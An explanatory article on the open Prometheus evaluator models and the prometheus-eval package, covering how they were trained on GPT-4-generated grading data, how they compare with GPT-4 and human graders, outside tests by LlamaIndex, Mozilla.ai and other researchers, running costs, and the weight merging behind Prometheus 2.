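# The prometheus-eval library and the adoption of open evaluator models

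## Why researchers wanted an open judge, and the first Prometheus model (2023)

Prometheus is a family of language models that grade the output of other language models. Its weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a model without using a company's API. The first version appeared in October 2023, and prometheus-eval, a Python package for running the models, followed in 2024.

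Seungone Kim, the founding paper's first author, was then a master's student at KAIST, a South Korean research university. Kim was also an intern at the AI lab of Naver, a South Korean internet company, working on an open judge that might replace GPT-4. Kim moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for a doctorate and still works on evaluation there.

### Grading with a language model

Answers to open questions are hard to mark automatically because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they give low scores to good answers that use different words. Human graders avoid this mistake, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge (or evaluator model) is a compromise between the two. A developer gives a language model the question, the answer and some marking instructions, and uses the mark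 it returns.

By 2023 the usual judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The best-known evidence for using it this way came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They put 80 two-turn questions to six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

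The same study also found that GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers. On a small set of maths questions, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) still lists sensitivity to answer order among the known failings of model judges, along with a preference for long answers and for the judge's own writing.

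Judges work in two main ways. In direct assessment, the judge sees one response, such as an explanation of photosynthesis for a middle-school student, and gives it a score, such as 3 out of 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "pointwise scoring." In pairwise ranking, the judge sees two explanations and picks the better one. Pairwise ranking can detect finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared.

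A score rubric is the written criterion, and for direct assessment it describes what earns each score. One rubric for the photosynthesis question covers whether a non-expert could understand the response. A response full of jargon earns a 1, one that is somewhat clear but still hard in places earns a 3, and one that needs no jargon earns a 5. A reference answer is a sample answer that would earn the 5. The one for this question compares plants to little chefs who need ingredients.

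Developers often want to grade answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model uses them to answer questions. LlamaIndex, a company that makes tools for RAG, published a tutorial called *Prometheus Evaluation* that uses Prometheus to grade answers drawn from the Llama 2 paper and an essay by the investor Paul Graham.

Researchers check a judge by comparing its scores with people's, often using Pearson correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a person scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never gave the same answer the same score. A high correlation for Prometheus therefore doesn't rule out that it is uniformly too harsh.

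### The case against GPT-4 as judge

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, accepted that GPT-4 graded well. They objected to depending on it.

Their first complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed how the model worked. Other researchers therefore could not study it or improve it as a judge, and a for-profit company controlled what counted as a fair evaluation. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the successor model, argued more specifically that the makers of proprietary models do not disclose their training data, which compromises fairness and reproducibility. A judge may have been trained on the test questions it is marking, or on the output of one of the models it is evaluating, and nobody outside the company can check.

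They also worried that a company could update the model behind its API, and that scores from before and after the update might no longer be comparable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had just reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, which called nearly every number composite. But this task is very different from grading essays, and OpenAI offered both dated versions at the time, so a careful user could have stayed with one.

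The Prometheus paper provides more direct evidence. On the MT-Bench questions, repeated runs of the June version of GPT-4 correlated at 0.952 with one another, while the March version's scores correlated with the June version's at only 0.857. Changing the version therefore moved the grades by more than the noise between runs, though hardly enough to make old results worthless. The problem has continued since 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 run twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two runs.

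The 2023 paper mentions privacy in only one sentence, which says that developers might not want to send their own model's outputs to OpenAI. The concern seems stronger for RAG, where a judge may also need to see the documents used to produce an answer, and those can be a company's internal files.

Price was another reason to want an open judge. Kim and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to grade four model variants in four sizes each, on 1,000 test items, could cost over $2,000. If that means 16 models, each of the 16,000 gradings would cost about 12.5 cents. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* lists April 2023 rates of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 6 cents per 1,000 of output. At those rates, a prompt of 3,600 tokens with a reply of 300 costs 12.6 cents, so the estimate is fair for long prompts and high for short ones.

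This argument has weakened the most of the four. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still lists the old model at the same rates, but it also lists GPT-4o mini, whose input costs one two-hundredth as much. Running a judge locally also means paying for graphics processors.

In Kim and colleagues' first experiments, even the largest Llama-2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, could not grade reliably by a custom rubric. A few groups had already trained open judges. Wolfe's *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* describes one of them, PandaLM, which picked the better of two responses based on a fixed mix of qualities such as clarity and conciseness. Kim and colleagues wanted a judge that would apply any criterion the user wrote.

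### How the team built Prometheus

To train such a judge, the team needed many answers graded under many different rubrics. No such dataset existed, so they used GPT-4 to generate one, called the Feedback Collection.

1. The authors wrote 50 detailed rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked for a new one, then had GPT-4 paraphrase the results. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.
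3. For each rubric GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that suited it, since a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss is no use on a maths problem. That made 20,000 instructions, each with a reference answer.
4. For each instruction GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. That made 100,000 graded responses.

In the last step, the team gave GPT-4 a score and had it write an answer of that quality. They generated exactly 20,000 examples of each score so that the trained model would not learn to favour one number. They also asked for as many sentences as the reference answer had, so that the model would not learn to reward length. However, the bad answers were imitations written by a strong model, and real weak models may fail in other ways.

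The team then fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model, on this data in two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The input has four parts: the instruction, the response to grade, the score rubric and the reference answer. The output is a paragraph of feedback, then a fixed marker, then the score. In the notation of the *Prometheus 2* paper:

*f*(*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), where *s* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

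Here *i* is the instruction, *r* the response, *a* the reference answer, *e* the rubric, *v* the written feedback and *s* the score. Putting the feedback first makes the model work through its reasons before it chooses a score. The marker lets a program find the score. Plain Llama-2-Chat often gave its score in a form that software could not read.

To test how much the rubric, the written feedback and the reference answer each mattered, the team retrained the 7B model without one of them at a time and measured how well its scores correlated with GPT-4's on rubrics it had not seen. The correlation was 0.847 with everything included, 0.745 without the rubric, 0.673 without the written feedback, and 0.626 without the reference answer. The team's explanation is that a judge with a reference answer no longer has to solve the task itself and can concentrate on the comparison. Using reference answers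 means extra work for users, because somebody has to write a good one for every test question.

Prometheus also still depends on OpenAI, despite the case against GPT-4. All its training feedback came from GPT-4, so it presumably inherits GPT-4's standards, including any mistaken ones. According to the model card, KAIST AI's *prometheus-13b-v1.0*, the licence is Apache 2.0, which is permissive, but the model and its data are also subject to OpenAI's terms of use for generated data. Users do gain a copy of the model that stays fixed, along with the data used to train it to grade.

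### What the first tests found

The main result measures how closely Prometheus 13B's scores match those of human graders. The team took 45 test items, each with its own rubric, from three sets: MT-Bench, a similar set called Vicuna Bench, and Feedback Bench, which the team had made by the same procedure as the training data. Nine paid graders scored the responses. Their scores had a correlation of 0.897 with Prometheus's, 0.882 with GPT-4's and 0.392 with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model.

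The graders also compared written feedback, which was shown in no fixed order. They worked in three groups, one for each pair of judges, and the group comparing Prometheus with GPT-4 preferred Prometheus's feedback 58.62% of the time. Graders rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical, a fault that a correlation can miss.

With only 45 items, a correlation of 0.897 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the lead of 0.015 over GPT-4 is too small to be meaningful. If three people compared the feedback and each finished all 45 items, there were at most 135 comparisons. The 58.62% figure would then have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the true margin would be wider because the same items and people recur. The result is decent evidence that Prometheus's feedback was no worse than GPT-4's on these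 items, but weak evidence that it was better.

The choice of items also favoured Prometheus, because the team had left out all maths and coding questions, where they acknowledged that GPT-4 was hard to beat. A coding example in the paper's appendix suggests why. The program is meant to count one particular word in a file, but it compares each word with itself, so it counts every word. GPT-4 caught the error and gave the program 3 out of 5, while Prometheus called it correct and gave it 5.

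A larger test, with GPT-4's scores as the standard, gave a more mixed picture. These are the Pearson correlations with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (FLASK is a set of 200 prompts with 12 broad rubrics):

| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.450 | 0.211 | -0.020 | 0.265 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
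| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), run again | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Training made Prometheus far better than the Llama model it started from, and it also beats GPT-3.5-Turbo on all four sets. Kim and colleagues said its win over GPT-4 on Feedback Bench was expected, because they had trained it on similar data. Elsewhere it agrees with GPT-4 only moderately.

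That is hard to reconcile with the human test. If two judges correlate with the same human scores at 0.897 and 0.882, they must correlate with each other at 0.58 or more. Across all of Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, their correlation was about 0.47. So the 45 items cannot have been typical of those benchmarks, and the 0.897 figure should not be applied to the full benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues concluded that an open model can come close to GPT-4 as a judge if it has a rubric and a reference answer. They recommended Prometheus as an alternative to GPT-4 for people developing new models. The human test gives this conclusion some support for everyday, non-technical answers, but it is much too small to establish parity in general. By 2024, the researchers themselves listed the first Prometheus among the weak evaluators.

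## The first outside tests of Prometheus (2023 to early 2024)

Three groups outside Kim's team tested the first Prometheus model within about half a year of its release. LlamaIndex tried it on RAG answers in December 2023. In March 2024, researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese internet company Baidu posted a comparison of four open judges, including Prometheus. Around the same time, Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the browser maker Mozilla, got the model running on a laptop.

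### Grading RAG answers alongside GPT-4

On 15 December 2023 LlamaIndex published *RAG Evaluation Showdown with GPT-4 vs. Open-Source Prometheus Model*. The company had a RAG system answer 100 questions about the Llama 2 paper, then had Prometheus and GPT-4 grade each answer for correctness, faithfulness and relevancy. Correctness was a score out of 5 for how well the answer matched a reference answer. The other two were YES or NO grades. Faithfulness, a check for invented facts, was whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and relevancy was whether the answer to the question was in line with that text.

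The tutorial notebook from LlamaIndex repeats the test on 44 questions about the Paul Graham essay. The last column below gives the agreement to expect if the two judges' verdicts had nothing to do with each other:

| Test | Prometheus: YES | GPT-4: YES | Same verdict | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper, faithfulness | 39% | 93% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 2 paper, relevancy | 57% | 98% | 59% | 57% |
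| Graham essay, faithfulness | 75% | 98% | 77% | 74% |
| Graham essay, relevancy | 86% | 95% | 82% | 83% |

On the Llama 2 paper, Prometheus agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often than chance would predict, though LlamaIndex described the results as "a decent amount of correlation." GPT-4 accepted 93% of the answers as faithful, so a judge that accepted 39% at random would have agreed with it on about 41% of them (0.39 × 0.93 + 0.61 × 0.07), almost as often as Prometheus did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, comes to 0.02 for faithfulness and 0.05 for relevancy.

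That doesn't mean Prometheus was grading at random. When one judge accepts nearly every answer, as GPT-4 did, chance-corrected agreement is a poor measure of the other judge. Given how often each judge said YES on faithfulness, they could have agreed on at most 46% of the answers, however good Prometheus was at spotting the bad ones. The published totals imply that GPT-4 rejected seven answers as unfaithful, and that Prometheus rejected five of those plus 56 that GPT-4 had accepted. They also imply that GPT-4 rejected only two answers on relevancy, and that Prometheus rejected both of them and 41 others.

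Sets of seven and two bad answers are too small to test whether a judge can find bad answers. The trial does show that Prometheus flagged many answers that GPT-4 did not, and that at least some of those flags were wrong. In the example that LlamaIndex printed, the RAG system had correctly answered that the Llama 2 models range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The retrieved text gives that range, but Prometheus wrote in its feedback that the text did not, and it rejected the answer on both measures.

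In fairness to Prometheus, it had not been trained to answer YES or NO, and the faithfulness and relevancy prompts included no reference answer. A five-point faithfulness rubric might have worked better, but LlamaIndex didn't try one.

The correctness test seems fairer because it uses the familiar scale and a reference answer, but the two judges had different instructions. LlamaIndex wrote that it used the same prompts for both, but in its code only Prometheus gets the custom correctness prompt, while GPT-4 gets the toolkit's standard one. On the Llama 2 questions, Prometheus's scores averaged 2.73 and GPT-4's averaged 4.03. GPT-4's most common score was 4.5, which the Prometheus prompt didn't allow.

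The custom rubric also had no obvious score for a correct answer that left something out. It reserved a 3 for relevant answers with mistakes and a 4 for answers that matched the reference but were less concise. Despite a separate instruction not to penalise omissions, Prometheus gave one answer a 3 because it didn't mention that Llama 2 beat other open chat models. GPT-4 took off half a point for the same omission. Some of the difference in averages therefore comes from the prompts, but Prometheus's severity fits the complaints of Kim and colleagues' human graders.

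In its notebook, LlamaIndex concluded that Prometheus wrote more detailed feedback than GPT-4 but misread the material more often. Its agreement with GPT-4 also varied so much between the two sets of questions that LlamaIndex advised caution when using Prometheus in production. LlamaIndex later published another notebook for Prometheus 2.

### Shrinking the model to fit a laptop

LlamaIndex had rented a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, but Mozilla.ai wanted to do without one. Its write-up, *Local LLM-as-judge evaluation with lm-buddy, Prometheus and llamafile*, probably dates from spring 2024, because it treats a CPU speed-up as recent, and Mozilla's *Llamafile’s progress, four months in* (2024) announced that speed-up in April.

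The company relied on quantization, storing the model's weights less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 5-bit number can take only 32. Quantization software rounds each weight to one of the few available values. It usually does this in small blocks of weights that share a scale, which keeps the rounding errors small. The model then needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware, but the errors can change its output.

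The test also used two open-source tools, llamafile and lm-buddy. llamafile packs a model and the software that runs it into a single file that works on six operating systems. lm-buddy, Mozilla.ai's program for fine-tuning and evaluation jobs, sent each prompt to the judge and added the feedback and score to the dataset.

Mozilla.ai graded the 320 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark three times with each version of Prometheus 13B, averaged the scores, and compared them with those of the original model and of GPT-4:

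| Version | Memory needed | Correlation with original | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 GB | 0.78 (second run) | 0.45 |
| 8-bit | 16.33 GB | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 5-bit | 11.73 GB | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2-bit | 7.93 GB | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The 74 GB figure probably overstates how much memory the original needs. At 16 bits each, its 13 billion weights take 26 GB. Mozilla.ai ran it with vLLM, a program that by default reserves about 90% of a graphics card's memory regardless of the model's size.

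Prometheus's output involves some randomness, so Mozilla.ai ran the original a second time and compared the two runs. They correlated at 0.78, shown in the first row of the table. The 8-bit version's 0.76 is close to that, so it lost almost nothing. The 5-bit version lost a little and the 2-bit version a lot. The original was less consistent than GPT-4, which correlated with its own rerun at 0.925 in Kim and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. Someone who uses Prometheus to compare two similar systems would need to average several runs or grade many answers.

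Agreement with GPT-4 seems to have been modest to begin with, and moderate quantization did not visibly reduce it. The 8-bit version had a higher correlation with GPT-4 than the original did, but with 320 prompts each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the difference may be due to chance. LlamaIndex noticed slightly more errors in the feedback when it tried a quantized version, which a comparison of scores would miss.

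Mozilla.ai also compared Prometheus's grades with those of its own staff, who graded answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Falcon to a set of questions in a RAG setting. The original Prometheus correlated with the staff grades at 0.73 and the 5-bit version at 0.70. Both figures are well below the 0.897 in the Prometheus paper, but still respectable for a custom rubric on a developer's own data. The write-up doesn't include the number of answers, so readers can't tell whether the difference between the two versions is due to chance.

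The two versions correlated with each other at 0.90 on these answers, compared with 0.68 on the Vicuna benchmark. One likely reason is that the answers came from both strong and weak models. Correlations tend to rise when answers differ widely in quality, because any competent judge can then rank most of them correctly.

### What a local grading costs

LlamaIndex spent about $1.50 on Prometheus and $15 on GPT-4 for the Llama 2 questions. Each question needed three gradings, so the cost per grading was about half a cent against five cents. LlamaIndex was paying $6.50 an hour for its graphics processor through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Mozilla.ai found the same type of card for $2.21 an hour, and timed the full Vicuna run of 960 gradings on several machines:

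| Hardware | Version | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | Original | 1 h 20 min | $2.95 |
| Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000, 16 GB | 5-bit | 1 h 46 min | $1.64 |
| Nvidia Quadro RTX 4000, 8 GB | 2-bit | 4 h 30 min | $1.62 |
| 32 AMD Epyc processors, no graphics card | 5-bit | 8 h 5 min | $9.13 |
| MacBook Pro M3 | 5-bit | 2 h 45 min | not priced |

The server without a graphics card cost half as much per hour as the A100 but was so slow that the whole job cost three times as much. The RTX 4000 saved almost nothing over the RTX 5000, and even the 2-bit model did not fit entirely into its memory.

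Running the A100 for 80 minutes at $2.21 an hour costs $2.95, or 0.31 cents per grading. Kim and colleagues priced about 16,000 gradings with GPT-4 at over $2,000. At the A100's speed, Prometheus would do the same number in about 22 hours for $49.

Even that figure may be too high for a user with a lot to grade. The A100 produced 44 tokens a second over 80 minutes, or about 220 tokens per grading, which is roughly the length of one piece of feedback. It was therefore probably handling one request at a time. LlamaIndex's notebook sends eight requests at once and completed 300 gradings in four and a half minutes, more than five times as fast.

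Prometheus was cheaper to run than GPT-4, but GPT-4o mini reads a 3,600-token prompt for about 0.05 cents, a sixth of what Mozilla.ai paid per grading on the A100. Since GPT-4o mini appeared, developers who care only about price have had little reason to rent a graphics card for Prometheus, unless the card can handle many requests at once. Developers who run Prometheus on a laptop they already own pay only for electricity and wait about ten seconds per grading.

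To Mozilla.ai's engineer, too, control mattered more than price. The engineer ran the evaluation on a plane until the laptop's battery died, and wrote about the "feeling of control" that came from not needing a cloud graphics card or anyone else's service.

Mozilla.ai did not keep the Prometheus job going for long. It archived the project on 24 September 2024 and moved its functions into a new tool called Lumigator, though *LM Buddy*, the project's GitHub page, still lists the command for the job. In *Let’s build an app for evaluating LLMs*, Mozilla.ai explained, without criticising Prometheus, that its work had shifted from fine-tuning towards evaluation and that it wanted something easier to use.

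Lumigator began with conventional metrics. When Mozilla.ai added an LLM judge, it chose G-Eval, which gives a general-purpose model criteria and steps to follow. It did so because G-Eval's scores match human judgment better than ROUGE does, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek V3 with Lumigator*. The judge could be an OpenAI model or one on the user's own server, such as Google's Gemma 3, according to the documentation page *Running LLM-as-judge evaluation*. Users could therefore still run a judge locally after lm-buddy, but with a general-purpose model instead of a specially trained one. Mozilla.ai has since archived Lumigator too. *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai* lists llamafile among the projects the company took on in 2025.

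### Unfamiliar formats and misleading answers

LlamaIndex's YES or NO questions had hinted that Prometheus might struggle outside the format it was trained on. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested this directly. They took four open judges (PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) and ran them on one another's test sets. These are the results for Prometheus and GPT-4:

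| Test | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus's own test set (correlation) | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| JudgeLM's pairs, both answers in one prompt | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| JudgeLM's pairs, each answer graded separately | 54.2% | not tested |
| MT-Bench, two-turn conversations | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 53.0% | 93.5% |
| LLMBar, four adversarial sets | 17.4% to 32.6% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

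The first row largely repeats Kim and colleagues' result on Feedback Bench. Prometheus had an advantage there because it was trained on similar answers, with labels that also came from GPT-4.

On JudgeLM's test, the judge must pick the better of two answers or call a tie. The researchers first put both answers into one prompt and asked Prometheus for two scores, which it hadn't been trained to do, and it got 24.6% right. Random guessing among the three outcomes would get about 33%. When they had Prometheus grade each answer separately and compared the scores, accuracy rose to 54.2%, so the format caused much of the failure. Separate grading can still easily produce ties between answers of different quality, because the scale has only five scores.

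LLMBar is a harder test, with adversarial pairs that each contain one answer that follows the instruction and one that reads well but doesn't. The researchers used the smaller Prometheus 7B here, and it chose correctly in only 17% to 33% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other three judges also scored below 50% on every adversarial set. A developer who used such a judge to choose between two chatbots could end up with the one that writes more smoothly rather than the one that does what users ask.

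The prompts that Huang and colleagues printed for Prometheus include a rubric but no reference answer. Kim and colleagues had found that the reference answer was the most valuable part of the input, so these tests probably understate how well Prometheus performs with its full prompt. But the lower figures may be more realistic for developers who don't have reference answers.

Huang and colleagues argued that a fine-tuned judge is a "task-specific classifier." In their view, training on one narrow task has reduced it to sorting answers into categories by whatever patterns worked on the training data, even though it looks like a general language model that reads a rubric and reasons about an answer. If they are right, the model's ability to write should not make it more accurate.

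To check, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which wrote out its verdict as Prometheus does. The second was the same model with its writing component replaced by a layer that outputs only a number or a category. The third was DeBERTa, an older Microsoft model about one-twentieth the size, which reads text but doesn't generate it. On the Prometheus test set with familiar rubrics, the three models scored correlations of 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835.

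This strongly supports the diagnosis on familiar material, where a small model that cannot write feedback does about as well as a large one. It also seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that Prometheus scored much less accurately when they removed the written feedback from its training. The way the models produce their scores may explain the conflict. Kim's team still had the model write its score as text, and in that kind of training a 4 counts as no closer to a 5 than a 1 does. A model that outputs a number directly can learn that 4 is close to 5. Written feedback may therefore help a model that has to write its score, without being necessary for good scoring in general.

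The three models' predictions also correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Models that correlate with the labels at about 0.83 and make independent errors would correlate with one another at around 0.69, so these three were making many of the same mistakes. That would be expected if they had all picked up the quirks of one dataset.

The comparison holds less well on Auto-J's test set, where DeBERTa agreed with the human labels only 31.7% of the time, against 47.6% for the Vicuna model that wrote out its verdicts. Huang and colleagues attribute this to DeBERTa's 512-token limit, which many of the items exceed.

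The LLMBar results are a bigger problem for the diagnosis. DeBERTa is purely a classifier, yet it beat Prometheus on all five sets, scoring 42.4% against 17.4% on one of them, so being a classifier can't be the only reason Prometheus picked fluent wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suggested that a model trained to produce fluent, wordy text also favors such text when judging. That is plausible, but GPT-4 was also trained to produce fluent text and did far better than any of these models, so the strength of the underlying model must matter too.

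Huang and colleagues advised developers to use fine-tuned judges only on material close to the training data, not as a general replacement for GPT-4. They doubted that more training data would fix this limitation. Kim's team soon removed one cause of it by training Prometheus 2 on both direct assessment and pairwise ranking.

A later version of their paper proposes a compromise called CascadedEval. The local judge grades everything, and a formula estimates its confidence from how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words, compared with its base model. GPT-4 then regrades the half with the lowest confidence. With JudgeLM as the local judge, this raised average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. The researchers did not try it with Prometheus. CascadedEval would halve the API bill, but a company using a local judge to keep its documents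 private would still send half of them to OpenAI.

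## Prometheus 2 and the prometheus-eval package (from May 2024)

Kim's team released small and large versions of Prometheus 2 in May 2024. The first Prometheus could only score one answer at a time, and Huang and colleagues had shown that it performed badly when a prompt contained two. The new models handle both direct assessment and pairwise ranking, and users can write the criterion for either format. The prometheus-eval package lets developers run the models with a few lines of Python.

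### Training two judges and merging them

For pairwise ranking, Kim and colleagues built a second dataset, the Preference Collection, from the Feedback Collection used to train the first Prometheus. The five responses to each instruction make ten pairs, so the 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher score counted as better. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback on what the two responses had in common and how they differed.

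Five annotators checked this feedback on a sample of 200 pairs. It matched the verdict in 99.5% of cases, and in 88% they preferred it to the two responses' original feedback joined together. They did not check the verdicts themselves, which rest on the assumption that a response GPT-4 wrote to score 4, for example, is better than one it wrote to score 3. The dataset has no ties, so a model trained on it always picks a winner.

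The team started from two open-weight models by the French company Mistral AI: Mistral 7B and the much larger Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on the Feedback Collection and another on the Preference Collection, then merged the two copies' weights. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

final = *a* × direct + (1 − *a*) × pairwise

Here "direct" and "pairwise" are the weights of the two trained copies, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.20 in one copy and 0.30 in the other, and *a* is 0.5, the merged model gets 0.25. The merged model is the same size as each copy, so it takes no more compute to run.

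The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear. It calculates how much training changed each weight from the base model, sets a random share of those changes to zero, scales up the rest to compensate, and combines the remaining changes from the two copies. The team compared six merging methods on the 7B model, and DARE-Linear did best overall, but only slightly better than plain averaging. It averaged a correlation of 0.660 on the direct assessment tests and 78.4% accuracy on the pairwise ones, compared with 0.652 and 78.1% for plain averaging. The choice of method mattered more for direct assessment, where the weakest method averaged 0.582, than for pairwise ranking, where all six averaged between 77.4% and 78.9%.

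### How well Prometheus 2 grades

On direct assessment, both new models agree with people and with other strong judges much more closely than the first Prometheus did. The table gives Pearson correlations, with GPT-4 in its November 2023 version:

| Judge | With humans, FLASK | With GPT-4, Vicuna Bench | With GPT-4, MT-Bench | With GPT-4, FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 | 0.492 | 0.404 | 0.462 |
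| Mixtral 8x7B, no judge training | 0.420 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.483 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.666 | 0.548 | 0.617 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.685 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | 0.694 | 0.717 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | – | – | – |

The first column matters most because it uses many human scores. FLASK has 2,000 graded responses, while the human test of the first Prometheus had only 45 items. Kim and colleagues wrote that the 8x7B model halved the gap between open judges and GPT-4. The gap was 0.230 for Prometheus 13B and is 0.124 for the 8x7B model, a reduction of close to half. But another open judge, Auto-J, had already reached 0.473 on the same test, and the reduction relative to Auto-J's gap is 40%.

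Prometheus 2 was trained on feedback from GPT-4, so some of its agreement with GPT-4 could be imitation. Its agreement with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that was not used to create the training data, is a useful check. The 8x7B model's scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with Claude's on the three test sets, up from 0.47 to 0.53 for Prometheus 13B, so it had learned more than how to imitate GPT-4.

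About two-thirds of the improvement came from replacing Llama 2 with Mistral 7B, a better base model of the same size. The first Prometheus 7B, trained from Llama 2, had an average correlation of 0.405 with GPT-4 over the three sets. Training Mistral 7B on the same Feedback Collection alone raised the average to 0.539, and merging the result with the pairwise copy raised it to 0.610.

For pairwise ranking, the team measured how often each judge chose the answer that people preferred, leaving out ties:

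| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, no judge training | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

HHH Alignment is a set of 221 pairs that test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The 8x7B model did well on it and on Auto-J's set, but on MT-Bench the extra training raised Mixtral's score by only half a point. GPT-4 scored higher on all three.

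The pairwise format is better for choosing between two answers than scoring each one and comparing the scores. On MT-Bench, the 8x7B model was right 72.0% of the time with the pairwise format and 61.7% with separate scores. Repeated runs still give different scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated gradings always agree, was 0.53 to 0.60 for the 7B model (about the same as for the first Prometheus), 0.64 to 0.79 for the 8x7B model, and 0.74 to 0.84 for GPT-4. Averaging several runs is still worthwhile, especially with the small model.

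### Was merging better than training on both datasets at once?

The obvious alternative to merging is joint training, in which one model learns from both datasets together. Kim and colleagues tried this too. The correlations below are with GPT-4, averaged over Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK, and the accuracies are averages over the three human preference sets:

| Training | 7B, correlation | 7B, accuracy | 8x7B, correlation | 8x7B, accuracy |
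|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairwise ranking only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merging | 0.610 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

The paper reports an average of 0.624 for the merged 7B model because its merging comparison lists a FLASK correlation of 0.659, which is the 8x7B model's figure. The 0.610 above uses the 7B model's correlation from the main results, 0.617.

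Merging clearly worked better than joint training for direct assessment. Joint training did worse than training on direct assessment alone, so learning the two formats together seems to have interfered with scoring. The evidence is weaker for pairwise ranking. Merging helped the 8x7B model by about four points, but the 7B averages are almost the same, and on HHH Alignment the jointly trained 7B model scored 80.1% and the merged one 74.7%. The merged model therefore did not score higher on every benchmark, though that difference is only 12 pairs out of 221 and could be chance.

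The team also tested whether merging helps only because averaging any two models smooths out their errors. They trained two 7B models on the same format with different random seeds and merged them. Average correlation fell from 0.539 to 0.517 for direct assessment, and accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.2% for pairwise ranking. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two formats. When they varied *a* in the formula, direct assessment worked best at 0.5, an equal mix, and pairwise ranking at 0.3, which puts more weight on the pairwise copy.

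The team could not fully explain this. Their best guess was that the two tasks are similar enough for the merged model to keep both skills, but different enough that training on them together causes problems.

### Two fixed formats

The main limitation Kim and colleagues admitted is that Prometheus 2 can grade only in the two formats it was trained on, giving an integer score from 1 to 5 or picking the better of two answers. A team that uses a 10-point scale, wants to rank five answers at once or grades with a checklist would have to change its method or use another judge. GPT-4 could follow any of these schemes from a good description. The researchers wrote that open models needed training to grade well, but lost flexibility once trained in one or two formats. Huang and colleagues made a similar criticism of the first Prometheus, and adding a second format only partly answers it.

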